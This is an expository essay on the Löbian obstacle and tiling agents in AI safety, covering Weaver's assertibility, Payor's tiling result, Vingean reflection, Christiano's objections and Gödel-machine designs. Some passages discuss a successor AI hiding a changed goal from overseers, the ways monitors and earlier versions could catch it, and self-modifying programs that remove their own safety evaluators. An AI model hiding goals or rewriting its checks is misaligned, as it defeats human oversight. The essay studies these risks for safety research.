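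Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, replaces provability with assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular theory. Writing W(A) for "A is assertible", the main rules are:

- A → W(A), which Weaver calls capture.
- If "A → B" and A are both assertible, so is B.
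- "A and B" is assertible exactly when both parts are, and "A or B" exactly when at least one part is.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.

Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, W(A) → A, because it would imply that every justification is sound, including those that rely on this principle. A version of the liar paradox shows the danger, using a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible".

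1. Suppose L is true. Then L is not assertible.
2. By capture, L is assertible. This is a contradiction, so L is false.
3. If W(L) → L were a rule, it would follow that L is not assertible. But that is equivalent to L, so L would be true as well as false.

Without the converse, the argument stops at line 2. Weaver also gives up the law of excluded middle for statements that contain W. With that law, a similar argument would make 0 = 1 assertible.

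### A theory that vouches for itself

Weaver adds these rules to a theory such as PA, along with one more axiom, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. If □ refers to proofs in the enlarged theory, that theory can prove the following about itself:

1. All the axioms except the extra one are assertible, because the extra axiom states this.
2. The extra axiom is assertible too, by capture.
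3. Each further line of a proof follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference, and the rules for W carry assertibility across that step.
4. So for every φ, □φ → W(φ).

Line 4 is a single sentence that covers every theorem. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it because its conclusion is W(φ), not φ. Weaver also changes the rule of action so that if A permits an action, W(A) permits it too. The spaceship builder can then act on □A, and also on "A or □A", because W(A) follows from either half.

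An agent using Weaver's system can also use Goodstein's theorem. PA proves that each case of the theorem is provable, so each case is assertible in Weaver's system. The rule for "for every" then makes the theorem itself assertible, and the agent may start the program that A0 could not.

The value of this self-endorsement depends on W, which the rules barely constrain. All of them hold if W applies to every sentence, including 0 = 1, so the theory can't prove that anything is *not* assertible. Weaver therefore proves from outside the theory that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves W(A) for a false arithmetical statement A, or W(W(A)), or the same with any larger number of Ws. Soundness is essential here, because if the original theory is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and an agent could then justify anything. The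 agent's safety still depends on the soundness of its original theory, which only an outsider can appeal to.

### When the successor may act

Weaver's method works well when A0 only searches for proofs and A1 takes all the actions. A0 reports that it has proved a particular statement, A1 concludes that the statement is assertible, and A1's rule lets it act. For an agent that rewrites itself, the equivalent would be a limit on which parts of its code it may change.

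A successor that acts for itself is harder, because A1 must approve all its decisions in advance. Suppose A0 acts only on proofs of its goal, G. A1 can prove that A0 will have a proof of G, and therefore that G is assertible, written W(G). If A1's rule accepts W(G), it may build A0. But A0's rule is stricter than A1's. If A0 also accepted W(G), A1 could conclude only W(W(G)). Each generation adds a W, so an agent that accepts nine Ws in front of G can build a successor that accepts eight, and so on, until the chain ends after nine successors.

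To continue the sequence of agents without end, Weaver introduces unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each larger by one than the next. The first agent must prove G with κ₁ Ws in front of it, its successor must prove G with κ₂ Ws, and so on. As with the axioms κ > 1, κ > 2, κ > 3, …, any one proof uses only finitely many of these equations, so no contradiction follows. But ordinary whole numbers can't satisfy all of them, because repeatedly subtracting one from a whole number eventually takes it below zero, so the numbers exist only in nonstandard models.

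This solution brings back the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares warn that any solution to the obstacle must avoid. Let G be "someone presses the button". If agent 1 waits, agent 2 either presses the button or has proved G with κ₂ Ws in front. In the first case G is true, and capture supplies as many Ws as agent 1 needs. In the second case agent 1 gets one extra W, which brings the total to κ₁. Either way agent 1 may wait, and so may every agent after it. Weaver's theorem about false statements does not rule this out, because it covers only ordinary numbers of Ws and κ₁ is not one.

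Weaver thought that a nonstandard solution was probably unavoidable unless the problem changed. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he cited the theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong as a precise version of this idea. At the time, he preferred parametric polymorphism to his own method, and he felt that "something essential" was missing from the description of the problem.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

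Philosophers and game theorists often describe a rational agent with a modal logic, which puts operators similar to the box in front of sentences. Kφ means that the agent knows φ, and Bφ means that it believes φ. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) asks what happens to these logics if the agent can also consider sentences about its own knowledge, such as "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 2".

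The proof of Löb's theorem never uses the fact that the box concerns proofs. It needs a self-referring sentence and Löb's three conditions, which have direct counterparts for knowledge:

- If the logic proves φ, it proves Kφ.
- If the agent knows φ → ψ and knows φ, it knows ψ.
- If the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. This is positive introspection.

Any logic that meets these conditions and proves Kφ → φ therefore proves φ. S4 meets them and has Kφ → φ as an axiom for every φ, since nobody can know something false. With self-referring sentences, it proves everything. S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, has the same axiom and adds negative introspection, by which an agent that doesn't know φ knows that it doesn't. Positive introspection follows from these two axioms, so S5 fails in the same way.

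KD45, a standard logic of belief, allows false beliefs but not contradictory ones. Its axioms include positive and negative introspection and imply ¬B⊥, which is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. Löb's theorem then gives ⊥, a contradiction. This result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem with "believes" in place of "proves".

A defender of these logics can reply that they are consistent as long as nobody adds self-referring sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people can think about such sentences, and that logicians already add a form of self-reference when they define common knowledge as "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". The second point is weak, because logicians can add common knowledge to S5 without contradiction. They can do so because the definition of common knowledge has no counterpart to the "if I know this sentence" that Löb's proof relies on.

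Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop both kinds of introspection. An agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, and can believe something without believing that it believes it. Knowledge still has to be true and belief still has to be consistent. Each logic also adds a mild condition on belief:

| Logic | If the agent believes φ, then |
|---|---|
| Reasonable (LSED-R) | it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ |
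| Supported (LSED-S) | it doesn't know that it fails to know φ |

Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem is no longer derivable for belief by describing a situation in which the axioms hold but positive introspection fails. Both logics still become inconsistent when one adds self-referring sentences, such as a sentence D that is equivalent to "the agent does not know D". The argument for this is shorter and doesn't need introspection.

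1. Suppose the agent knows D. Knowledge is true, so D holds, which means that the agent doesn't know D. This is a contradiction.
2. So the agent doesn't know D.
3. That is equivalent to D, so the logic has proved D.
4. Whatever the logic proves, the agent knows. So the agent knows D, which contradicts line 2.

Philosophers call this argument the paradox of the knower. Ahrenbach's situation contains no sentence like D, so it doesn't rule the argument out. The argument doesn't work for belief alone, because line 1 requires that whatever the agent knows is true. Dropping that requirement for knowledge would also block the argument. Ahrenbach considers this but sets it aside as contrary to the history of Western philosophy.

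The requirement is also the part that matters for building a successor. "If A0 knows that b is safe, then b is safe" is the soundness schema with "knows" in place of "can prove". From a logic of belief that guarantees only consistency, A1 could conclude that A0 doesn't contradict itself, but that isn't enough to show that A0's actions are safe.

### Relying on a logic without proving it sound

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* keeps the logic unchanged but disputes the definition of trust as a formal proof that another agent's conclusions will be true. It accepts Löb's theorem and the proofs in the 2013 paper, but argues that an agent already relies on its logic L without such a proof and can rely in the same way on someone else's proofs in L.

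A commenter replied that this produces a new system, L′, which is L plus the belief that L is sound. As on the ladder of theories, an agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L but not agents that use L′, including itself.

The author answered that A1 doesn't need A0 to share the belief. Both agents can hold L′ while accepting only proofs in L, so neither has to trust anything stronger than L. The author added that a definition under which an agent can't trust itself is a bad one.

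In the exchange that followed, the commenter separated the principles an agent acts on from those it would endorse if asked. The obstacle is that a proof-based agent can't endorse all the principles it acts on. The author finally concluded that the agent doesn't need to endorse them, and that relying on another agent's proofs is enough as long as those proofs are sound.

This works if A0 is a theorem-proving assistant, the case Weaver had already solved. The author acknowledged this, calling the actions that follow from a proof a pretext for the question about reasoning. But the actions matter once A0 can build successors of its own. A1's argument for building A0 relies on the belief that L is sound, so it is a proof in L′, and A1 can't use it if A1 accepts only proofs in L. If A1 acts on proofs in L′ and A0 acts only on proofs in L, A1 can build A0, but A0 can't build another agent like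 itself. This is the step from PA+1 to PA on the old ladder, and it allows one generation of successors.

### Accepting chocolate

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, presents a problem that isolates the question of successors. Someone offers a program chocolate, or shows it another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors that starts with it. It could easily ensure this by refusing all successors, but it should also accept a broad range of them.

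Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, starts with the natural solution. A program X is good if X accepts the chocolate and so does every program that can be reached from X by a finite chain in which each program accepts the next. Equivalently, X is good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The program Bot accepts the chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when □good(Y), meaning that a sound theory T proves that Y is good.

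Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that Bot is good. But Bot doesn't accept itself:

1. Bot accepts the chocolate, so good(Bot) is equivalent to "for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y)".
2. Let Y be a program that refuses the chocolate. T proves that Y is not good, so for this Y line 1 gives □⊥ → ⊥.
3. If T proved good(Bot), it would therefore prove □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥, which a sound theory can't do.

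Payor's change is to the definition of "good". Let good\*(X) mean

X accepts the chocolate, and for every Y, if X accepts Y then □good\*(Y).

The definition refers to itself only inside a box, so the diagonalization lemma supplies such a formula. Let Bot\* accept the chocolate, and accept Y exactly when □good\*(Y). For Bot\* the definition becomes

for every Y, if □good\*(Y) then □good\*(Y).

This is trivially true, and T proves it. So □good\*(Bot\*) holds, and Bot\* accepts itself.

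Bot\* also accepts every program that Bot accepts, and the proof uses Löb's theorem, which stopped Bot from accepting itself. Let P be the statement "for every X, if □good(X) then □good\*(X)". Suppose that T proves P and that T proves good(X). Then T proves that X accepts the chocolate. If X accepts some Y, that run of X can be checked in T, so T proves good(Y) and, by P, good\*(Y). All of this reasoning can take place inside T, so T proves good\*(X). Hence T proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. Bot\* accepts Bot too, because for Bot the definition of good\* reduces to P.

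### What the change gives up

Bot\* proves that X will accept the chocolate and that any successor X accepts will come with a proof of the same kind. It does not prove that the successors after X will accept the chocolate. An outsider has to argue that if T is sound, each proof in the chain is correct, so each program in turn accepts the chocolate.

Payor's definition includes the box in the goal, so an agent no longer needs to infer Safe(b) from □Safe(b), the step that A1 lacked in the register world. Payor thinks the method works because it requires a proof for each new successor as it arises, instead of one proof in advance that all later proofs are reliable.

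One commenter thought that the self-referring definition might have many solutions, in which case Bot\* would trust exact copies of itself but not programs built on a different solution. Quining has this weakness. The commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that all the solutions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

Payor calls the result brittle and gives a case where it fails. Suppose a program accepts Y when T proves that a proof of good\*(Y) exists. If T is sound, that program accepts the same successors as Bot\*. But Bot\* rejects it, because approving it would require a proof of "if □□good\*(Y), then □good\*(Y)" for every Y. If Y refuses the chocolate, Löb's theorem turns such a proof into a proof that T is inconsistent.

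The definition also limits how successors can differ from Bot\*. Bot\* accepts Y exactly when □good\*(Y) holds, so a program is good\* if it accepts the chocolate and accepts nothing that Bot\* would refuse. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reports that Wei Dai had proposed a program with this rule by email, and Payor says that the idea is not new. A successor may be faster or better at finding proofs, but it may not accept anything that can't be justified in T.

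The method would be dangerous for a goal like pressing the button. Suppose a program counts as good\* if it either presses the button or hands over to a successor that is provably good\*. If a program never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself, the claim that it is good\* is equivalent to that claim's own provability in T. The claim is therefore a Henkin sentence, and T proves it by Löb's theorem. The program passes the test even though the button is never pressed. Accepting chocolate is different because every program in the chain has to do it, so a failure would occur at a definite step.

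### The problem as posed in 2013

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* asked how an agent could approve the construction of agents very similar to itself. None of the four proposals achieves this under the original rule, which requires a proof that the successor's actions are safe. Weaver solves the related problem of relying on an assistant's proofs, but his extension to successors that act needs nonstandard numbers and fails the button test. Ahrenbach replaces the problem with one about an agent's knowledge of itself. The replacement logics fail under the self-reference they were meant to handle. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* redefines trust and does not solve the original problem.

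Payor also replaces the problem by weakening what the agent must prove, but the weaker requirement is useful. When the goal is to avoid failures, it lets equals approve one another without κ or large cardinals, and an outsider need only assume that T is sound to conclude that no failure ever occurs.

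## What is Vingean reflection, and could testing replace it?

A1 couldn't approve A0 by listing the numbers that A0 would write, because then it could have written them itself. The Vingean principle generalizes this: no repair can require an agent to work out its successor's exact actions in advance. In 2015 Fallenstein and Soares built on the principle to define Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can reason reliably about a successor cleverer than itself. They studied the problem with agents that use proofs. Critics replied that an agent with good judgement would need no special method, and that ordinary testing would catch most bad successors.

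### Knowing the outcome but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the principle after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 about how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that if a parent could work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. So the parent has to approve the successor without first computing all its actions.

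IBM's chess computer Deep Blue shows that this is possible. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Vingean Reflection*, its programmers didn't know which moves it would play against Garry Kasparov or how he would reply, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. From this they could conclude that it would choose its moves to win, and choose them well.

The principle still lets a parent predict some actions. A1 can be sure that a sound A0 won't write 3 and 5. With enough time, a parent may even be able to predict any single action. Deep Blue's programmers could in theory have worked through its search by hand, but it would have taken them far longer than the match lasted. A successor that runs its parent's search on a faster computer is smarter only in that it gets answers sooner.

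### Why ordinary decision theory doesn't help

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose an action without having fully planned its later ones. Backward induction, the textbook method for making a series of choices, doesn't allow this. To value an action now, the agent must already know what it would do in every situation that could follow, through to the last step, so it has to do all its successor's thinking in advance. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, it would have to consider ten billion histories to plan five steps ahead.

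Expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, fails to reflect the Vingean principle, according to the abstract MIRI published with the 2015 report. Fallenstein and Soares turned to proofs because a proof about "every action b" covers actions the agent has never considered. They thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

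The research agenda uses two military systems to show how checking a program differs from checking a mind. Existing verification methods could show that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An artificial general running an entire war would be harder to check, because it would keep devising strategies nobody had expected. The agenda also points out that people already use formal logic where they need extreme reliability, for example in autopilot software. An AI about to build something smarter than itself might do the same, even if it reasoned less formally about everything else.

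Kumar (2017), who had worked with Fallenstein on the HOL proofs, was cautious about formal methods for AI. In a set of slides, he called proofs about AI systems premature because it was still unclear what the systems should be required to do. He made an exception for Vingean reflection, where formal logic serves as a model of how one agent could reason about a more powerful one.

The agenda treats Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle as separate technical problems. The obstacle concerns agents that want very high confidence in successors that reason similarly. Vingean reflection is a broader problem that even an agent that never proved anything would face.

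### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares had already described an agent for this purpose in their 2014 paper, the one with an untrusted suggester, a verifier and a fallback policy. After an observation o, the suggester must support its proposed action a with a proof of

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f),

where f is the fallback action and EU is expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent never has to calculate either side. It needs only a definition of EU that a proof can refer to.

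Fallenstein and Soares relate this division between suggester and verifier to a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted an AI that was probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. The verifier, with "do nothing" as the fallback, is meant to make the AI almost certainly not destructive. The designers choose a suggester that they hope will make it beneficial.

Now suppose that the proposed action installs a successor with a suggester, verifier and fallback of its own. The agent can put a lower limit on the value of this action by proving two things:

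1. If the successor always took its own fallback action, installing it would still be at least as good as the agent's current fallback.
2. Whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its own fallback.

For example, let doing nothing be worth 0.5. Installing the successor brings a 10 per cent chance that something outside the agent disrupts the machine, which would leave a value of 0.2. Otherwise the successor runs normally, and its fallback is worth 0.6. A successor that always fell back would be worth

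0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56.

This is more than 0.5, and anything the successor does better than its fallback can only raise the total. The agent can therefore approve the successor without predicting any of its actions. The calculation includes the chance of disruption because Fallenstein and Soares treat the agent as part of the physical world, where other things can interfere with its workings.

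The first step is a claim about the environment and may be provable by ordinary means. The second requires trust in the successor's proofs, for which the agent needs the soundness schema. To supply it, Fallenstein and Soares use existing repairs. They count two as partial solutions: the ladder that starts seven levels above ZFC, and Fallenstein's endless sequence of sound theories, which they call more promising. They write that a fully satisfying solution "remains an open problem".

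*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* notes that the best repairs already handled both standard test cases, the obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but that people were still dissatisfied and found it hard to say clearly what was missing. Participants in the workshop behind the post therefore looked for harder tests, including the notebook and the copy that has already decided. Weaver's idea of letting □A permit whatever A permits, extended to any number of boxes, handles the notebook, since reading an old theorem adds a box. It doesn't handle the copy, because the agent can tell that the copy had a proof of safety with some number of boxes but can't prove what the number was.

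Vingean reflection specified what a repair must do but offered no new way around Löb's theorem. It ruled out some apparent solutions, such as a parent agent that, before switching on its successor, simulates everything the successor would do.

Later work still separates an untrusted source of proposals from a strict check on them. Amin, whose system of interpreters accepts a change to itself only with a proof, argues that progress in verification and large language models is a reason to revisit self-modifying programs. A language model suits the suggester's job because it can produce many candidate changes, none of which has to be accepted without a proof.

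### Would good judgement be enough?

Paul Christiano, who had helped Fallenstein find the sequence of sound theories, doubted that the problem needed separate work. His argument in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* starts with an agent A that shares our values and can estimate any quantity as well as we can. A is considering an outcome that includes another agent, B, which might be a new design or a later version of A. A can estimate how good this outcome would be, as it would any other quantity. Since A's estimates are as good as ours, it won't predictably rate B too high or too low. If B has the same aims, A should recognise that B's existence will tend to be good.

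In Christiano's view, approving a successor is a special case of making decisions under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. He expected researchers to solve the general problem on the way to human-level AI, and thought they could safely leave any remaining difficulty about successors to a human-level AI.

MIRI's agenda accepts much of this in a footnote, granting that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about building successors. It still recommends checking this case specifically, because human designers make mistakes and so much depends on the result. The two sides thus disagree about how far designers can count on having given an agent good general judgement.

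Christiano's argument assumes this judgement, so it can't show that a particular design has it. A1 could be excellent at arithmetic and engineering and still be unable to approve its own copy. This problem may be limited to agents that act only on proofs, but someone has to check whether other designs have the same kind of problem.

Christiano also considered the worry that a mistake about reasoning could become permanent. If the designers left out a valid pattern of inference, the first AI would regard that pattern as an error and build successors that reject it too. He was sceptical, because an agent that wants to make correct predictions will tend to adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce them. People debated and revised the rules of logic in this way, and they trust themselves because of their record, not an axiom.

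He proposes that an agent treat its own judgements like those of a wise colleague, as evidence that other evidence can outweigh. If it learns that it gives a statement a probability of 49 per cent, and also learns that the statement is true, it starts believing the statement. The agent does not adopt the general principle "whatever I believe is true", which Löb's theorem would turn into a contradiction. But a track record is most informative about situations like those that produced it, and a much more capable successor will deliberately go beyond those situations.

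### How many rewrites?

Yudkowsky's 2013 case for proof on LessWrong, in which a thousand rewrites with independent one-in-a-thousand risks left about a 37 per cent chance of survival, assumed a great many rewrites. Christiano disputed the number. Once AI does most of the work of designing AI, ten improvements of 30 per cent each make the system more than 13 times as productive:

1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8.

By then the early work is obsolete, and the new system can take over the problem. He concluded that we should think of "tens" of changes, and that talk of "billions" was misleading. Ten rewrites, each with the same risk, leave a 99 per cent chance of survival.

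A 30 per cent improvement may itself consist of many small ones. Christiano recommended collecting these into packages, and estimated that waiting for each package to be complete would slow progress by less than 25 per cent. Packaging reduces the number of decisions but not the number of changes, so if each of the ten packages contained a hundred changes with an independent one-in-a-thousand risk, the chance of survival would again be 37 per cent. Christiano answered that the failures of related changes are highly correlated, so one can't simply multiply the risks. Ordinary software updates combine many small features, and they fail far less often than multiplication would suggest.

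The disagreement then comes down to which errors testing would miss. Christiano thought the dangerous kind was narrow: a bug that leaves the program behaving almost exactly as intended while changing what it aims at, and that the new system then has a motive to hide. He expected such bugs to be easier to avoid than bugs in general, and gave several reasons why people or earlier AI systems could detect them:

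- An earlier version can watch its successor at work.
- Several supervisory systems are unlikely to fail in the same unforeseen situation.
- A system that decides when to deceive must do some calculation to decide it, and overseers can monitor calculations.
- A successor that is only slightly more capable can explain its work to the earlier version, which can evaluate the finished product.

He added that the worst software flaws usually matter because attackers search for them, and that designing an AI generally involves no attacker.

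These are good reasons to expect high confidence from testing. Even if a parent can't predict its successor, as the Vingean principle holds, it can still observe it. But observation covers only what the successor has done so far, so it could never confirm a goal such as "the registers never change again", and it comes too late if the first serious error is irreversible. Christiano's case is strongest when improvements are small, early failures are survivable and the older system can still understand the newer one's work. A proof would matter most where one of those conditions fails.

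### Does the logic stand in for anything practical?

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that reviewed several MIRI papers in 2016, raised a related doubt in an internal review of Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL. The reviewer understood MIRI to believe that natural approaches to robust reasoning would resemble logical reasoning, so obstacles to proofs would also hinder practical reasoners. Soares replied that this didn't quite capture MIRI's view.

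The reviewer also declined to count model polymorphism as a contribution of the paper, because Fallenstein had proposed it earlier. Soares answered that MIRI had chosen the paper mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem prover. The exchange didn't settle whether future agents will need to reason in anything like HOL, since better tools for reasoning in HOL don't show that they will.

Fallenstein and Soares had given two reasons of their own in 2014 for studying agents that rely on proofs. First, they wrote that formal logic is badly suited to the physical environment but is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and they thought a self-improving AI would probably use it whenever it needed very high confidence in a property of its successor's code. Second, they expected many features of their analysis to have counterparts in agents that don't rely on proofs.

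The first reason looks weaker for systems built on large language models. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, distinguish the model from the ordinary symbolic source code around it, which handles tools, memory and the order of operations. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers set by training that are far too numerous to fit into the text the model can read at one time. A proof about the surrounding code could be useful, but it would establish little about a successor whose important differences were in its weights.

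### Two Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 is the purest design for self-improvement by proof. One part of its program works on problems and earns rewards. Another searches for proofs, using axioms about the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the program's own initial state. The machine's utility is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The search aims at theorems that compare two futures:

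the utility of switching to a new program at time t > the utility of not switching at time t.

If the machine finds a proof before time t, it hands control to the new program. That program can rewrite almost all the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

The second future includes everything the machine might gain by continuing its search. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any rewrite the search might find later, and Schmidhuber called each rewrite proved better in this way globally optimal. The comparison covers the rest of the machine's life, so it also includes the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites.

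For this result, Zhang and colleagues assume that the axioms are consistent. The axioms must also be true, because a consistent theory can still prove a false comparison. Even if they are true, the Löbian obstacle stops the machine from approving another machine that uses the same theory.

Schmidhuber was not worried by the limits Gödel's theorems set. He argued that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much about it either. The Löbian obstacle is a difficult case for that defence, because a person who believes the machine's theory is sound can see that an equally careful successor would be safe, even though the machine has no proof of it.

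The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but drops the requirement for proof. A language model proposes changes to the code of a programming agent, and the system tests each new version on coding tasks. It stores working versions in an archive and tends to build further changes on the better performers. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model stayed the same, so these gains came from the code around it.

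Testing therefore found useful rewrites without anyone having to prove them useful. But the scores measure programming ability, and don't directly show whether a version has kept its intended goal. A version with a different goal that still solved the tasks would score just as well. The Darwin Gödel Machine also doesn't trust its successors in the sense that A1 needed to. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it relies on benchmarks and evaluation standards that people designed. It uses these to approve new versions.

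A good score today may also be a poor guide to how well a version's descendants will do. The original Gödel machine's proofs take descendants into account because they compare whole futures. The later Huxley Gödel Machine tries to estimate descendants' performance statistically, using results from whole lines of descent. Other systems let the tests develop along with the agents, which makes the tests harder to outgrow but a less stable standard.

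Zhang and colleagues name OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba among the companies investing heavily in systems that improve themselves. They report in their survey of such systems that practical designs have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantee with statistical estimates and benchmark results.

### Trust for a limited number of steps

In their own design, published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues also give up on proving that a successor is reliable. Their program contains a full description of its own code. It simulates that code for at most T steps, so the simulation is guaranteed to end, then scores the record of the run and uses the score to write a modified version. It can run candidate modifications in the same way before accepting one.

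Zhang and colleagues cite the Löbian obstacle as a reason no consistent system can fully certify a successor of the same structure. They ask instead for a weaker "approximate successor trust" over the same T steps. They don't say how good the approximation must be or how an agent would know it had achieved it, and they don't prove that a successor which passes will behave well afterwards.

Even a perfect simulation of T steps can miss a failure that comes later. A successor could leave the registers alone for T steps, then write 3 and 5 at step T + 1 and lose 1,000 units. The agents that use κ also prove safety for a limited number of steps, but their proofs must hold whatever number κ stands for, so no successor can pass by waiting for a particular step. Unlike proof, simulation also requires the parent to carry out the successor's T steps to learn what it will do, which is the method the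 Vingean principle was meant to replace.

Zhang and colleagues give a second reason for the limit. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell for every possible successor whether it performs above a given standard. This is less of a problem for an agent with a suggester and verifier, which don't have to settle every case because the agent takes its fallback action whenever a proof is missing. Such an agent will reject some good successors, but it needs no time limit on the successor's behaviour to avoid bad ones.

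Zhang and colleagues also prove that a version of their program is equivalent to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and shares its optimality. But in that version the scoring step accepts only a formal proof that a rewrite is better, so the Löbian obstacle returns. The version that relies on approximate trust has no guarantee of optimality.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program of the kind they study can reach any source code by some sequence of rewrites, including code without its original safety rules or without the evaluator that enforced them. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows only that the program's structure doesn't prevent this. A careful evaluator might still prevent it. They conclude that reliable limits have to be outside the code that the program can change, and they recommend a human veto and regular external audits. For systems that could fully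 model and rewrite themselves, they also call for formal verification, citing MIRI's tiling agents as one example.

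## Does the obstacle survive when proof gives way to probability?

An agent that acts on probabilities doesn't have to prove that its successor is always right. In the register world, writing a pair of numbers is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above about 98 per cent. Suppose A0 writes a pair only if it gives that pair at least a 99 per cent chance of being correct. A1 can build A0 if it expects at least 99 in 100 such pairs to be correct. A1 doesn't need the soundness schema, which rules out any false conclusion.

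This helps only if A1 can hold such a belief about an agent whose probabilities come from the same method as its own. A1 must then assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which brings self-reference back in a new form.

### A language that describes its own probabilities

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a partial way around Tarski's theorem, under which a language can't contain its own truth predicate. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains that a language can still contain a symbol for the probabilities a system gives to that language's sentences.

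The construction starts with a theory T, such as PA or ZFC, and a function P that gives every sentence a probability. P is coherent if models of T can be drawn at random so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in the model drawn. A coherent P therefore gives 1 to every theorem of T and 0 to every contradiction. The language also gets a new symbol, written P('φ'), meant to stand for the probability of φ.

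Coherence doesn't make the symbol match the function. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* gives the example of a coherent P that assigns 1 to φ but 0 to the statement P('φ') = 1. The reflection principle excludes most mismatches of this kind. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

In words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does.

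Adding the converse would produce a contradiction. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P('G') < 1. If both directions held, P(G) would be below 1 exactly when the system was certain that P('G') < 1. Since G is equivalent to P('G') < 1, P(G) would then be below 1 exactly when it was equal to 1.

Under the one-way principle, such sentences have intermediate probabilities. Now let G be equivalent to P('G') < 0.5. If P(G) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be 0.5. The system is certain that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower interval around 0.5, but it can't be certain that the value is exactly 0.5, because then it would be certain that G is false. A comment under *Reflection in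 Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, uses G to show that a system restricted to the probabilities 0 and 1 can't satisfy the principle.

### A solution that no program can compute

The proof that a suitable P exists turns the problem into a search for a fixed point:

1. Take the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to T. The set is convex, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member. It is also compact, a technical condition that the last step needs.
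2. For any assignment Q in the set, list every true statement of the form a < Q(φ) < b, and write the symbol P in place of Q.
3. Let f(Q) be the set of assignments that are certain of everything on Q's list. It isn't empty, because T says nothing about the new symbol. One can take any model of T and let the symbol stand for Q.
4. If assignments Q₁, Q₂, ... approach Q, and members of f(Q₁), f(Q₂), ... approach R, then R belongs to f(Q). This relies on the strict inequalities. If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so do the values that assignments close enough to Q give to φ.
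5. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some P belongs to f(P). This P is certain of everything on its own list, as the reflection principle requires.

The proof gives no method for finding P, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges, and no program could compute it. If a program could approximate every value of P as closely as one liked, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and add each sentence or its negation to T, whichever it first finds to have a probability above one third given the choices already made. One of the two always has a probability of at least one half, so the program would never get stuck. The result would be a consistent theory that contains PA and settles every sentence of arithmetic, and a program could decide which sentences belong to it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by the logician Barkley Rosser, rules this out.

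The argument applies to any coherent assignment over arithmetic, with or without reflection. Such an assignment can at best be limit-computable, which means that a program's estimates can converge to its values, but the program can't calculate how close they are. An agent that has to decide by a deadline must therefore rely on estimates of unknown accuracy. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) constructs a limit-computable prior for an extended language of arithmetic.

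### Löb's theorem loses a step

Stuart Armstrong examined in 2013 what becomes of Löb's theorem in a system of this kind. Let □ₐφ now mean "φ has probability at least 1 − a". Löb's three conditions have natural counterparts, in which a, b and c are positive numbers that may be as small as one likes:

- If the system proves φ, it proves □ₐφ.
- It proves □ₐ(φ → ψ) → (□_b φ → □ₐ₊b ψ).
- It proves □ₐφ → □_c □ₐ₊b φ.

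If φ has probability at least 98 per cent, the system can be almost certain that φ has probability at least 97.9 per cent, but perhaps not that it has probability at least 98 per cent. The extra b in the last condition allows for this gap and doesn't come from adding up errors.

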